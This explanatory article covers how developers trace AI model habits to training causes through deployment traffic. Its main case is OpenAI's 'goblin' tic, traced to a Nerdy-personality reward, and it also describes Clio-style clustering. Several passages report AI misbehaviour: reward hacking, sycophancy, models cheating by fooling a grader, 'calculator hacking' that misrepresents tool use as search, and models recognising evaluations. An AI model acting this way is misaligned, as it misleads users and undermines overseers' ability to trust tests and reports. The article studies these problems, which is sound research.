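# Tracing model behaviors to their training causes with aggregate deployment traffic

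## What does it mean to attribute a behavior to a training component?

Attributing a behavior to a training component means claiming that one part of an AI model's training produced the behavior, or at least made it more common. A training component is any part of training that the developer could have left out or changed, such as a dataset, a scoring rule or a whole stage. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic use many components to train a chat model before release. The finished model sometimes has a habit that nobody intended, such as a pet phrase or a tendency to flatter.

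A developer can look for the origin of such a habit in deployment traffic, the conversations and agent sessions that real users have with a released model. In an agent session, the model works through a task with tools such as a code editor or a browser. The developer counts how often the habit occurs, breaks the count down by product, setting, topic or model version, and compares the pattern with its records of the model's training. The best-documented case is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which traces ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins to a reward meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality.

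### How developers make a chat model

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion tokens for the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The resulting base model can continue text in almost any style, but it does not reliably behave like an assistant.

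Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes a pretrained model more like an assistant by training it to imitate example responses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), humans write some of these examples and existing models write others, so a new model may inherit some of its manner from an older one.

In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model generates responses, called rollouts, to a set of prompts, and the developer's software scores them. Training then makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The score is a reward signal, and there are usually several. OpenAI mentions signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and notes that their relative weights shape the model's final behavior.

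*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) defines the total reward in its last reinforcement learning stage as the sum of a reasoning reward, a general reward and a language reward. The reasoning reward checks answers in mathematics, code and logic against fixed rules. The general reward comes mostly from separate models that score helpfulness and safety. The language reward is the proportion of words in the model's reasoning that belong to the target language, and DeepSeek introduced it because an earlier model kept mixing English with Chinese. Each of these rewards is a training component, and the schedule arguably is too. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps because it found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking, where a model earns high scores without doing what the score was meant to measure.

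In practice, developers loop back to earlier training stages. Near the end of one reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek sampled responses from the partly trained model, kept the good ones and used them for another round of SFT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the size of that dataset as about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems. A verbal habit that reinforcement learning has strengthened can enter the SFT data this way. If the developer reuses that data, the habit can reach the next model even after the original reward signal is removed.

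Pipelines also branch. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the Allen Institute for AI's open models, which include an Instruct variant for following instructions and a Think variant for long reasoning. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), both variants go through SFT on reasoning examples before they split, because that stage improved the Instruct model's math and code. Someone tracing a quirk in Olmo 3 Instruct would therefore have to search data prepared for a reasoning model. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a pipeline with even more branches. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for domains such as mathematics and coding, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, then trained a single model to match the output probabilities of more than ten of them, with a weight on each specialist.

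### What developers add after training

Users always interact with the trained model as part of a larger system. The developer places a system prompt, a set of instructions, before the user's conversation. Users can select a personality setting, a style that the system prompt describes to the model. Sometimes the developer has also trained the model for that style with a separate reward signal. Memory adds material about the user, which according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* can include past chats, files and content from connected apps such as Gmail. Users can also write their own standing instructions. The system also includes tools such as web search, settings for how long the model reasons before it answers, and the serving software that assembles the input and runs the model.

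These layers interact. According to OpenAI's help page on personalities, a saved memory may override or reduce the visible traits of the selected personality, and changing the personality also affects existing conversations. A single conversation can therefore contain responses generated under two settings, and a developer that logs only the current setting will label some of them with the wrong one.

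Any of the layers can change behavior without new training. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent in the spring of 2026 to a lower default for reasoning effort, a caching bug and a line in the system prompt. Sometimes a layer is paired with a training component. Each reasoning mode in *DeepSeek-V4* had its own length penalties during reinforcement learning, and the most thorough mode also puts a special instruction at the start of the system prompt. If responses in that mode show an odd habit, the instruction, the training or both could be the cause.

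### Slices, rates and shares

A slice is a part of the traffic that shares a recorded property. Some properties, such as the model version or the product, are already available. Others require a model to read and label the conversation. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai website. Anthropic supplied the language, model version and number of turns, along with machine-assigned labels such as the kind of request and how much was at stake. The Stanford researchers received totals for groups of conversations, including tables that crossed one property with another.

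Studies of deployment traffic rarely include all of it. Shao and colleagues had only consumer chats, which did not include Anthropic's coding agent. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments from their main ChatGPT analysis. A behavior that occurs only in coding agents would not appear in either dataset.

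Two numbers describe how a behavior is spread over slices. The rate is the number of occurrences per response. The share is the part of all occurrences that falls in one slice. Take an invented model that overuses the phrase "let's unpack that", and suppose its developer offers a tutoring mode. In a week of a million responses the count might come out like this:

| Slice | Responses | Occurrences | Rate per 100 responses | Share of occurrences |
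|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring mode | 100,000 | 6,000 | 6 | 40% |
| Everything else | 900,000 | 9,000 | 1 | 60% |
| All traffic | 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 1.5 | 100% |

Tutoring mode supplies 10% of the responses and 40% of the occurrences, so its rate is four times the overall rate (40 ÷ 10, or 6 ÷ 1.5). It is six times the rate in all other responses. Both multiples are correct, so a reader needs to know which one a developer is quoting.

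A slice's share of occurrences depends on the size of the slice, so it can change even when the model doesn't. If exam season doubled the tutoring traffic to 200,000 of the million responses, and the rates inside and outside tutoring mode stayed the same, there would be 12,000 occurrences in tutoring mode and 8,000 elsewhere. The tutoring share would rise from 40% to 60%, and the overall rate would rise from 1.5 to 2 per 100.

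It also matters whether a behavior is counted per response or per conversation. Shao and colleagues found that conversations averaged 6.5 turns for throwaway tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones. If a rare phrase had the same chance of appearing in every response, the proportion of *conversations* containing it would be nearly twice as high for high-stakes tasks. An investigator could then look for a training component that makes the model favor the phrase in high-stakes work, when the difference is due only to conversation length.

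### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim the developer can make about its invented model is that the phrase is concentrated in tutoring mode. The table establishes this if the counting is sound. But the claim is only about traffic, and something other than training could explain the pattern. Students may ask questions that invite unpacking, or the tutoring system prompt may tell the model to break problems down.

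In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) measured signs that Claude.ai users might be handing their beliefs or decisions over to the assistant. These signs became more common in conversations on which users had submitted feedback, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers declined to attribute the increase to any model version, because users' trust in AI and the mix of people giving feedback may also have changed.

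A stronger claim is that a particular component favors the behavior. Suppose the developer trained tutoring mode with its own reward signal. The developer collects pairs of responses to the same task, one with "let's unpack that" and one without, and finds that the signal usually scores the response with the phrase higher. This preference could have produced the pattern in the table, but the comparison doesn't show that it did. The signal may have carried too little weight to make a difference, or the model may already have used the phrase 6 times per 100 responses after SFT, before any training on the tutoring reward.

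The strongest claim is counterfactual, that without the tutoring reward the phrase would not have appeared or would have been rarer. Those two outcomes are easy to confuse. Suppose the developer trained a second model without the tutoring reward, and it used the phrase 2 times per 100 tutoring responses where the original used it 6 times. The reward would then have made the phrase three times as common, but would not be its only source.

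Evidence that a component favors a behavior does not establish whether removing the component would change the behavior. If the SFT data would have produced the habit anyway, removing the reward changes little, however strongly the reward favors the phrase. A component can also make a behavior more common without favoring it, by weakening something that suppresses it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic (flattering and agreeable). Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can also favor agreeable answers directly, so the new signal could probably have increased sycophancy in both ways. OpenAI added that each change had looked beneficial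 individually and that several may have contributed in combination, so there may be no single component responsible.

### Why developers turn to traffic

Prepared tests can miss problems that show up in deployment, though catching them before release would be simpler. The GPT-4o update's test results generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users also went well. But OpenAI had no pre-release test that tracked sycophancy, and the problem was clear within two days of the full rollout.

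Other behaviors are too mild for anyone to think of testing. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a conversation in which ChatGPT ended almost every message with the same offer to continue, over eight consecutive turns, until the user asked it to stop. One such offer is harmless, so a test that grades single responses would not flag it.

Prepared tests can also miss rare behaviors. Williams and colleagues measured "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.4. At that rate, a test of a thousand ordinary prompts would produce about 0.35 cases on average. Models can also detect that they are being tested. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 labeled real traffic as an evaluation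 5.4% of the time and traditional evaluations almost 100% of the time, which matters if models behave differently when they detect a test. However, user conversations are private, so outside evaluators generally cannot examine evidence from real traffic, as OpenAI acknowledged in June 2026.

Developers can use other evidence alongside the counts. In replay, they cut off a recorded conversation at a user message and study another model's next response, so that two models face the same requests. Training-data attribution estimates which training examples made a particular output more likely. In ablation, developers remove or change one component, hold the rest fixed and compare the results. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) used the same later training settings for a treated version of the open model OLMo 2 and its control.

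## How did OpenAI trace "goblin" to a reward signal?

OpenAI began measuring how often ChatGPT used the word "goblin" in November 2025, just after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the new model was oddly overfamiliar in conversation, so the company looked for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included. OpenAI compared how often ChatGPT used them before and after the launch, and found that "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

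The goblins showed up only in the model's answers, usually as metaphors, and any single "little goblin" was harmless. They did not cause a falling test score or a jump in a training metric, which a developer can match to a particular change. Comparing versions also left too many possible causes, because a new version can differ from the old one in its data, rewards and system prompts at once. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time, and returned to them a few months later, with GPT-5.4.

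### The breakdown by personality

Both OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger increase in GPT-5.4. People on the forum Hacker News discussed the question *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* One commenter pointed out that engineers already use "gremlins in the machine" as shorthand for a system's hidden complexity, and that such metaphors might be useful in a model's explanations. That could account for some creatures in technical answers, but it doesn't explain why they became more common from one version to the next.

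This time OpenAI broke the count down by personality setting. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of all "goblin" mentions, so its rate of mentions per response was about 27 times the overall rate.

The Nerdy system prompt described the model as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" that must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The parts OpenAI published don't mention goblins or any other creature. OpenAI regarded the prompt as a partial explanation, which seems right, since a model told to be playful will use more playful words whatever its training rewarded.

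OpenAI also argued that if a broad internet trend were the cause, "goblin" would have appeared more evenly across the traffic. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a model that had picked up the word from social media would probably also use it most when the system prompt called for whimsy. OpenAI could use the concentration to decide where to look, but not to rule out the pretraining data as the cause.

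A comparison between versions *within* each personality is more informative. PC Gamer took these figures from a chart in OpenAI's post:

| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Multiple of the GPT-5.2 level |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | fell | below 1 |

If these are rates, and if OpenAI used the same Nerdy prompt with both models, the prompt can't explain a fortyfold rise, so something about the newer model must have changed. The order of the rows is also suggestive, with the playful personalities at the top and the businesslike ones at the bottom.

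### What the Nerdy reward favored

Because "goblin" had become more common over several releases, OpenAI suspected the part of training that teaches models to follow personality instructions. It used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare reinforcement learning rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts from the same task that contained neither. Comparing within the same task matters because some tasks yield more reward than others. If goblins came up mainly in easy storytelling tasks, an overall comparison would show higher reward for rollouts that mentioned them, even if the word itself had no effect on the reward.

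The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to give higher scores to responses with creature words than to responses without them.

That percentage is a share of datasets, so a tiny difference in one dataset counts as much as a large difference in another. OpenAI does not report the size of the differences or the number of datasets. The smallest number of datasets that can give 76.2% is 21, with a positive difference in 16. If the reward had no leaning and each of the 21 datasets were an independent coin flip, 16 or more would come out positive only about 1.3% of the time. OpenAI picked this reward out from several, which makes a chance result somewhat more likely, but chance is still a poor explanation.

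The audit can't show whether the reward gave responses higher scores for the word "goblin" or for the style around it. OpenAI built the reward to favor playfulness, and responses with "goblin" are presumably more playful in other ways too. The distinction hardly matters for the effect on the model, because reinforcement learning makes the whole of a high-scoring response more likely, so a word that appears often in such responses becomes more common.

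Controlled experiments suggest that a grader's preference for certain words can grow into a habit in the model being trained. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers planted biases involving word choice, format, tone and self-praise in the model that scored responses, one bias per training run. The word and self-praise biases both led to reward hacking on each of two datasets. After a certain point in training, the biased score kept climbing while an unbiased score leveled off or fell. Some of the affected models lost very little on general benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, so a developer who watched only those would have seen almost nothing wrong. These researchers knew which bias they had planted, whereas OpenAI found its bias afterward. Without knowing the size of the preference, it's hard to say how much of the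 rise in "goblin" the reward could have produced.

### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses generated under the Nerdy prompt, which left the other third of goblin mentions unexplained. To see whether the habit was transferring, OpenAI tracked the mention rate during training in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, so OpenAI concluded that the broader habit probably came from the Nerdy training.

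A relative increase compares each rate with its own starting point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mentions went from 1 to 4 per 100 responses with the prompt, and from 0.05 to 0.2 per 100 without it. Both rates quadrupled, although the first grew by 3 per 100 and the second by only 0.15.

Two such different rates might move together because of how a language model turns scores into probabilities. The model assigns every possible next token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to that score. If training adds the same amount *d* to the score of "goblin" in every context, it multiplies the word's probability by about *e*^*d* in each one, as long as the word stays rare. With *d* at about 1.39, both invented rates quadruple.

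So the parallel rise suggests that training raised the word's score more or less regardless of the prompt, but it doesn't identify which part of training did so. The Nerdy reward could have done it, because the model uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) under every prompt. But another reward that applied to all conversations and happened to favor whimsical metaphors would have produced the same two curves. The audit counts against the second explanation, since the Nerdy reward stood out from the rest, but OpenAI doesn't give figures for the other signals. It also doesn't report a training run without the Nerdy reward, which is the experiment that would distinguish the two explanations.

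The release figures are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's account. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions grew about fortyfold under Nerdy but less than twofold under Default, which is far from the same proportion. However, OpenAI's account follows samples during training, while the release figures compare two finished models, whose users may have changed between releases. OpenAI doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

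*RL creates split personas*, an essay on reward hacking, describes a mechanism that might reconcile the two sets of figures. According to the essay, reinforcement learning in one setting produces both a general change in the model and a conditional change that applies only in situations like the one in training. Training in other settings then weakens or cancels the general change, while part of the conditional change survives. If this happened in OpenAI's models, which is only a guess, "goblin" spread everywhere at first, and later training reduced its use in ordinary conversations but not under the Nerdy prompt.

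### The feedback loop

Transfer within one training run is only part of OpenAI's explanation. The company also proposes a loop that can carry a verbal tic from one round of training into the next:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in rollouts.
4. The developer uses some of those rollouts as examples for SFT.
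5. The model learns to imitate the examples and produces the word still more readily.

After the fifth step, the model's new rollouts mention goblins more often, and those rollouts can go into the next set of examples. OpenAI adds that preference data, in which a label marks the better of two responses, can spread a tic in the same way.

The fourth step could also spread the habit beyond the Nerdy setting. If a developer saves a response from a Nerdy rollout without the Nerdy prompt, SFT teaches the model to write that way even without that prompt. OpenAI does not say how it stored its examples.

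OpenAI's evidence for the fourth step is a search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5, which found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The investigators later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too. They found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so they evidently looked at how the data used a word as well as how often. Any large SFT dataset will contain some mentions of goblins, if only because people ask for fantasy stories, and OpenAI gives no count and no comparison with the data for an earlier model. It also doesn't say how many of the examples came from rollouts that the Nerdy reward had scored. The search shows that the data could have passed the habit on, but not whether the habit would have been weaker without those examples.

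### Retiring the personality

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after the launch of GPT-5.4, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. A drop of about two thirds would be expected if two thirds of the mentions came from Nerdy conversations and users of that setting then saw the word at the same rate as everyone else. The drop confirms that the Nerdy setting made the model use the word more often, but it isn't evidence about the reward, because the model's weights did not change.

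For the same reason, withdrawing a feature doesn't undo its training. The Nerdy prompt disappeared with the setting, but the reward had changed the model's weights months earlier, and those weights stay as they are until the developer trains the model again. Even a new model can pick up the habit if its training data includes responses from the old one.

GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet according to OpenAI it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy, so the Nerdy prompt can't be responsible. The feedback loop would produce such an increase, but GPT-5.5 differs from GPT-5.4 in many other ways, any of which could have contributed. OpenAI also doesn't make clear whether GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning still included the Nerdy reward or whether the habit came from the SFT data alone.

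OpenAI has since removed the reward signal from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. Both fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tried the model in Codex, and OpenAI added a line to the model's instructions there. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted that line the day before OpenAI published its explanation. It begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals" and makes an exception only for creatures clearly relevant to the request.

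OpenAI also published a command for users who want the goblins back. It copies the model's instructions to a temporary file, deletes every line that contains "goblins" and starts Codex with the remaining instructions. Anyone could measure how much the deleted instruction suppresses the habit by running the same tasks with and without it. This ablation would change the prompt but not the model's training.

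PC Gamer's writer called the instruction a band-aid and doubted that OpenAI had dealt with the root cause. That criticism is fair for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI did change the training for later models. Even if a later model stopped using the word "goblin", that wouldn't prove the diagnosis was correct, because OpenAI changed the reward and the data together. Removing examples that contain the word would probably make it rarer whatever had caused it.

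### Goblins before GPT-5.1

OpenAI dates the habit to GPT-5.1 but says it may have started earlier, and at least one user's chat history supports that. In Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), a blogger searched their ChatGPT history and found "gremlin" in a GPT-4o conversation from November 23, 2024. The word came up often in March and April 2025. "Goblin" first appeared on March 27, 2025, probably also from GPT-4o, although the blogger could no longer load that conversation.

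The blogger suspects social media. Tumblr users have long called themselves gremlins and goblins. In 2024, OpenAI made a deal to train on Reddit content and reportedly made another with Tumblr's parent company. The blogger concedes that this is a guess without better dates.

One person's history can't establish a rate, and a "gremlin" in 2024 and some goblins in early 2025 are consistent with a large increase in late 2025. The two explanations are also compatible. Reinforcement learning can only reward what appears in the rollouts, so the Nerdy reward could only reinforce the word if the model already used it occasionally. The model may have picked up the word from social media data and then used it more often because of the reward. If so, the title of OpenAI's post is slightly too broad, since the investigation mostly concerns why the goblins became so common.

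Ace Linguist also noticed that the creatures appeared in casual chat but never in Codex, which the blogger always addressed in an authoritative voice. A commenter on the LessWrong post *goblin mode 24 hours later* had instructed GPT-5.5 to have a wry sense of humor, and reported that after they told the model they liked a goblin remark, it mentioned goblins every other turn. Both accounts are anecdotal, but they suggest that a playful tone can bring out the word without the Nerdy prompt.

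In the LessWrong post, which appeared before OpenAI's explanation, the author sent short prompts to five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, ten times each. When asked what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each mentioned goblins once in ten tries, and the three newer models never did. When asked for a favorite word starting with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 not at all. The author took these results as evidence against an artifact of reinforcement learning, and leaned toward explaining the goblin mentions as a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out.

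The results are weak evidence against OpenAI's account. A model that mentioned goblins in 26% of its answers would produce none in ten tries about 5% of the time, and the real rates in ordinary chat are surely far lower. One-word answers also leave no room for metaphors, where the habit appeared. The tests do show how hard it is to detect a mild verbal habit with a handful of prompts, even when the tester knows which word to look for.

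OpenAI published so few numbers that its findings are harder for outsiders to check. Its text gives no absolute rates, so a 175% rise might mean going from 1 to 2.75 mentions per 100,000 responses or from 1 to 2.75 per 100. In *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, Bogdanovici criticizes the lack of absolute rates and confidence intervals, and also wants to know how much of the effect came from the prompt, the reward, the SFT data and users who imitate the model's vocabulary. Sampling error is probably a minor problem for counts over traffic as large as ChatGPT's. It could matter more for the training curves, where the "nearly the same" proportion may be based on far fewer samples.

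### A small-scale test of transfer

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closest to an outside replication in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They had a small open model, Qwen3-4B, answer ordinary user requests under the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, plus an instruction to always include "Goblin". They kept only the answers that followed this instruction and used them to fine-tune copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, each under one of 15 system prompts. They then measured how often each copy mentioned goblins under its own training prompt and under others.

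How much the goblin habit transferred to other prompts depended heavily on the training prompt. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of responses under that prompt and 39.4% under others. When it was the Nerdy line, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, with a rate 61.9 percentage points higher there than under others. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how far a prompt moves the model from its default persona, the character it adopts with no system prompt. They measured this distance using the model's internal activations before fine-tuning. Across four trained behaviors, greater distance was associated with less transfer, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

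On its own, this counts against OpenAI's story, since the Nerdy line was one of the prompts that contained the habit. But the order of training changed the result. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues first taught the model to mention goblins with no system prompt and then trained it again under a specific one:

| Training | Mentions under the specific prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
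|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

In the last row, the second round of training took place entirely under the specific prompt, yet mentions under other prompts rose from 46.4% to 68.0%. This looks much like the parallel rise OpenAI saw. ChatGPT's models were already mentioning goblins in ordinary conversations before GPT-5.4, so the Nerdy reward may have strengthened a habit that was no longer tied to any one prompt. If so, the early goblin mentions in Ace Linguist's chats make OpenAI's claim of transfer easier to believe.

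The goblin experiments used SFT on examples that all contained the word, which is a much less subtle method than a reward that slightly favors it. The same researchers used reinforcement learning for another behavior, cheating on coding problems. They trained Qwen3-4B under a prompt describing an expert Python programmer, with a grader that the model could fool. The model then cheated on 49.8% of problems under that prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat. So reinforcement learning under one prompt can spread a behavior widely even when no rollouts are reused in later SFT data.

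Zhao and colleagues also tried to prevent the spread by penalizing any change in how the model responds with no system prompt. Qwen3-4B still learned to mention goblins in 61.0% of responses under the "helpful assistant" prompt, but the rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%. A developer could try the same penalty to keep an optional playful personality from affecting conversations that don't use it.

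## How are behaviors counted without people reading the conversations?

OpenAI could count mentions of goblins with a word search because a researcher had already noticed the word. A word search takes little compute and gives the same result every time. But it only matches letters, so a search for "goblin" also counts fantasy stories that users asked for, and a word search doesn't work for flattery, which has no fixed wording.

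Developers can count behaviors like flattery with a grader, which is a model or rule that labels whether a response shows the behavior. If the grader is a model, the developer writes a question, such as whether the assistant praised an idea without giving a reason. The model answers it for each response, and software adds up the answers. This kind of grader can recognize flattery in any wording, but it makes mistakes, and when the behavior is rare the mistakes can outnumber the real cases.

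Word searches and graders both need someone to name the behavior first. To discover unnamed behaviors, developers can have a model summarize each conversation and then sort the summaries into clusters of similar content. An investigator might notice a habit in the clusters and then write a grader to count it.

### How Clio works

The best-documented tool for this kind of discovery is Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced in *Clio* (2024). It takes a sample of conversations through seven steps:

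1. Clio extracts facets, which are properties of each conversation. Ordinary code computes the simple ones, such as the number of turns. A small Claude model supplies the rest, such as the language or a short summary of the user's request, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists.
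3. The k-means algorithm divides the summaries into *k* clusters. It places *k* centers, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its summaries, and repeats until little changes. The analyst chooses *k*, which can run to many thousands.
4. A larger Claude model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description.
5. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
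6. Another model checks the descriptions and removes clusters that still contain private information.
7. Claude arranges the remaining clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can go from writing assistance in general down to help with a dark comedy.

The analyst sees titles, descriptions and totals, but no conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations.

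The clusters depend on the question used to summarize each conversation. If the summaries describe what the user wanted, a tax question whose answer mentions a goblin will land in a cluster about tax, and the results won't show the goblin. To find a verbal tic, the analyst would have to ask about the assistant's style.

### How accurate the clusters are

Tamkin and colleagues had people check each stage by hand. The reviewers compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Half of the conversations were a random sample, and safety software had flagged the other half. The most common error was leaving out some of the requests in a long conversation about several topics. The reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

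To test the whole pipeline, the researchers had Claude generate 19,476 conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 known categories. Clio grouped the conversations into small clusters, then assigned each cluster to a category. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set of conversations about harmful topics, its accuracy was 84%. These figures somewhat overstate how well Clio discovers categories, since it had the list of categories when it made the final assignment.

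The bigger limitation for attribution is that these tests concerned topics, while someone tracing a quirk wants to know what the model did. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the 2024 accuracy figures do not apply to questions about the model's behavior or the user's emotions, which the original researchers did not validate. In the closest test from 2024, Claude rated how concerning conversations were from 1 to 5. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings of the same 200 conversations. That is good enough for sorting conversations, but a model can rank them well and still call far too many of them concerning.

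### What has changed since 2024

Anthropic first used Clio internally to study how people used Claude and to look for abuse. Anthropic's post announcing the tool, *Clio* (2024), describes a network of automated accounts that generated spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic could see the pattern in the clusters.

The company has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let a few outsiders use it in a limited way. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford study was the one by Shao and colleagues. The teams wrote questions, and Claude answered them for every conversation. Insights clusters the answers to open-ended questions and tallies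 the answers to multiple-choice and numeric ones, so it can also work as a grader for a known behavior.

The pilot's results depended heavily on how the teams worded their questions. Anthropic's staff refine their questions over weeks, but the outside teams could not, because each new dataset would have needed another privacy review. They practiced instead on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, and these errors were hard to catch because nobody could look at the conversations. Anthropic withdrew all the results for one of the Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had made the descriptions misleading.

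The wording of a question can make problems look more common or more serious than they are. Anthropic warns that if a question asks for a flaw in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. The descriptions can then exaggerate it, so that ordinary agreement with the user becomes "uncritical sycophancy". An investigator who asked how the model had flattered each user would conclude that it flattered everyone. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable" and using fixed categories to measure how common something is. Open-ended clusters can then show what each category contains.

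### How to compare slices

Clio records several facets of each conversation, so an analyst can see how one varies with another. For each cluster, Tamkin and colleagues divided a language's share of the cluster by its share of the whole sample. They found, for example, that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to discuss elder care. The same calculation gives the Nerdy personality's 27-fold rate of goblin mentions. Using model version instead of language would show which kinds of conversation had become more common after a release. For METR's study, Anthropic chose a sampling window that included a Claude release so that METR could compare usage before and after it.

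Traffic from the old and new models can only be compared if both are sorted into the same set of clusters. According to Anthropic, even two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. One run might group flattery about business plans with flattery about poems, while the next might separate them. An analyst who clustered each model's traffic in a separate run could mistake this difference in clustering for a change in behavior. Analysts can avoid this by pooling the traffic, clustering it once, and then splitting each cluster by model version.

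Fixing the list of concepts in advance avoids the problem. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) proposes this approach and lets one record count toward several concepts. That overlap suits model behavior better than k-means does, because a response can be flattering, wordy and wrong at once. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics, but its tool assigns each conversation to a single cluster.

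### Starting from unhappy users

OpenAI's discovery method, which Sheahan described in January 2026, starts from users' reactions. Reasoning models look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, check whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and write a diagnosis with quotations as evidence. Models then cluster the diagnoses to find common faults.

A user's reaction can reveal faults that are hard to see in the response alone. One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete selected data, which could have meant certain cells or entire rows. The macro it wrote deleted entire rows, and the user reported that all their data was gone. A grader that saw only the request and the code might well have passed the response.

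Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. They are therefore a good place to look for violations, but most violations may still be in other conversations. For example, if mood worsened in 5% of conversations (an invented figure), those conversations would include only about 10% of the ones with violations. The method will also tend to miss habits that users enjoy or don't notice, probably including occasional use of the phrase "little goblin".

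To check the method, Sheahan compared three models whose differences were already publicly known. The judges found that GPT-5's faults were more likely than GPT-4o's to involve a stiff conversational tone, and that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements. They found GPT-5.1 more honest and correct than GPT-5, and better at following instructions. These findings matched OpenAI's internal tests and social media posts. So the method can detect real differences between versions, at least when they are large enough for users to complain about. However, it can't separate a change in the model from a change in its users. OpenAI's later work on replaying conversations addresses this problem.

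### What the privacy protection guarantees

Clio protects user data with access rules and a series of filters. When Anthropic uses Clio for research, its employees have no access to raw conversations, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*. But a separate safety version produces results that a few authorized employees can link back to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues explain that this version skips the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit because it is meant to find accounts that break the rules.

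The filters offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final clusters, but this only shows that the filters worked on that sample, when nobody was trying to defeat them.

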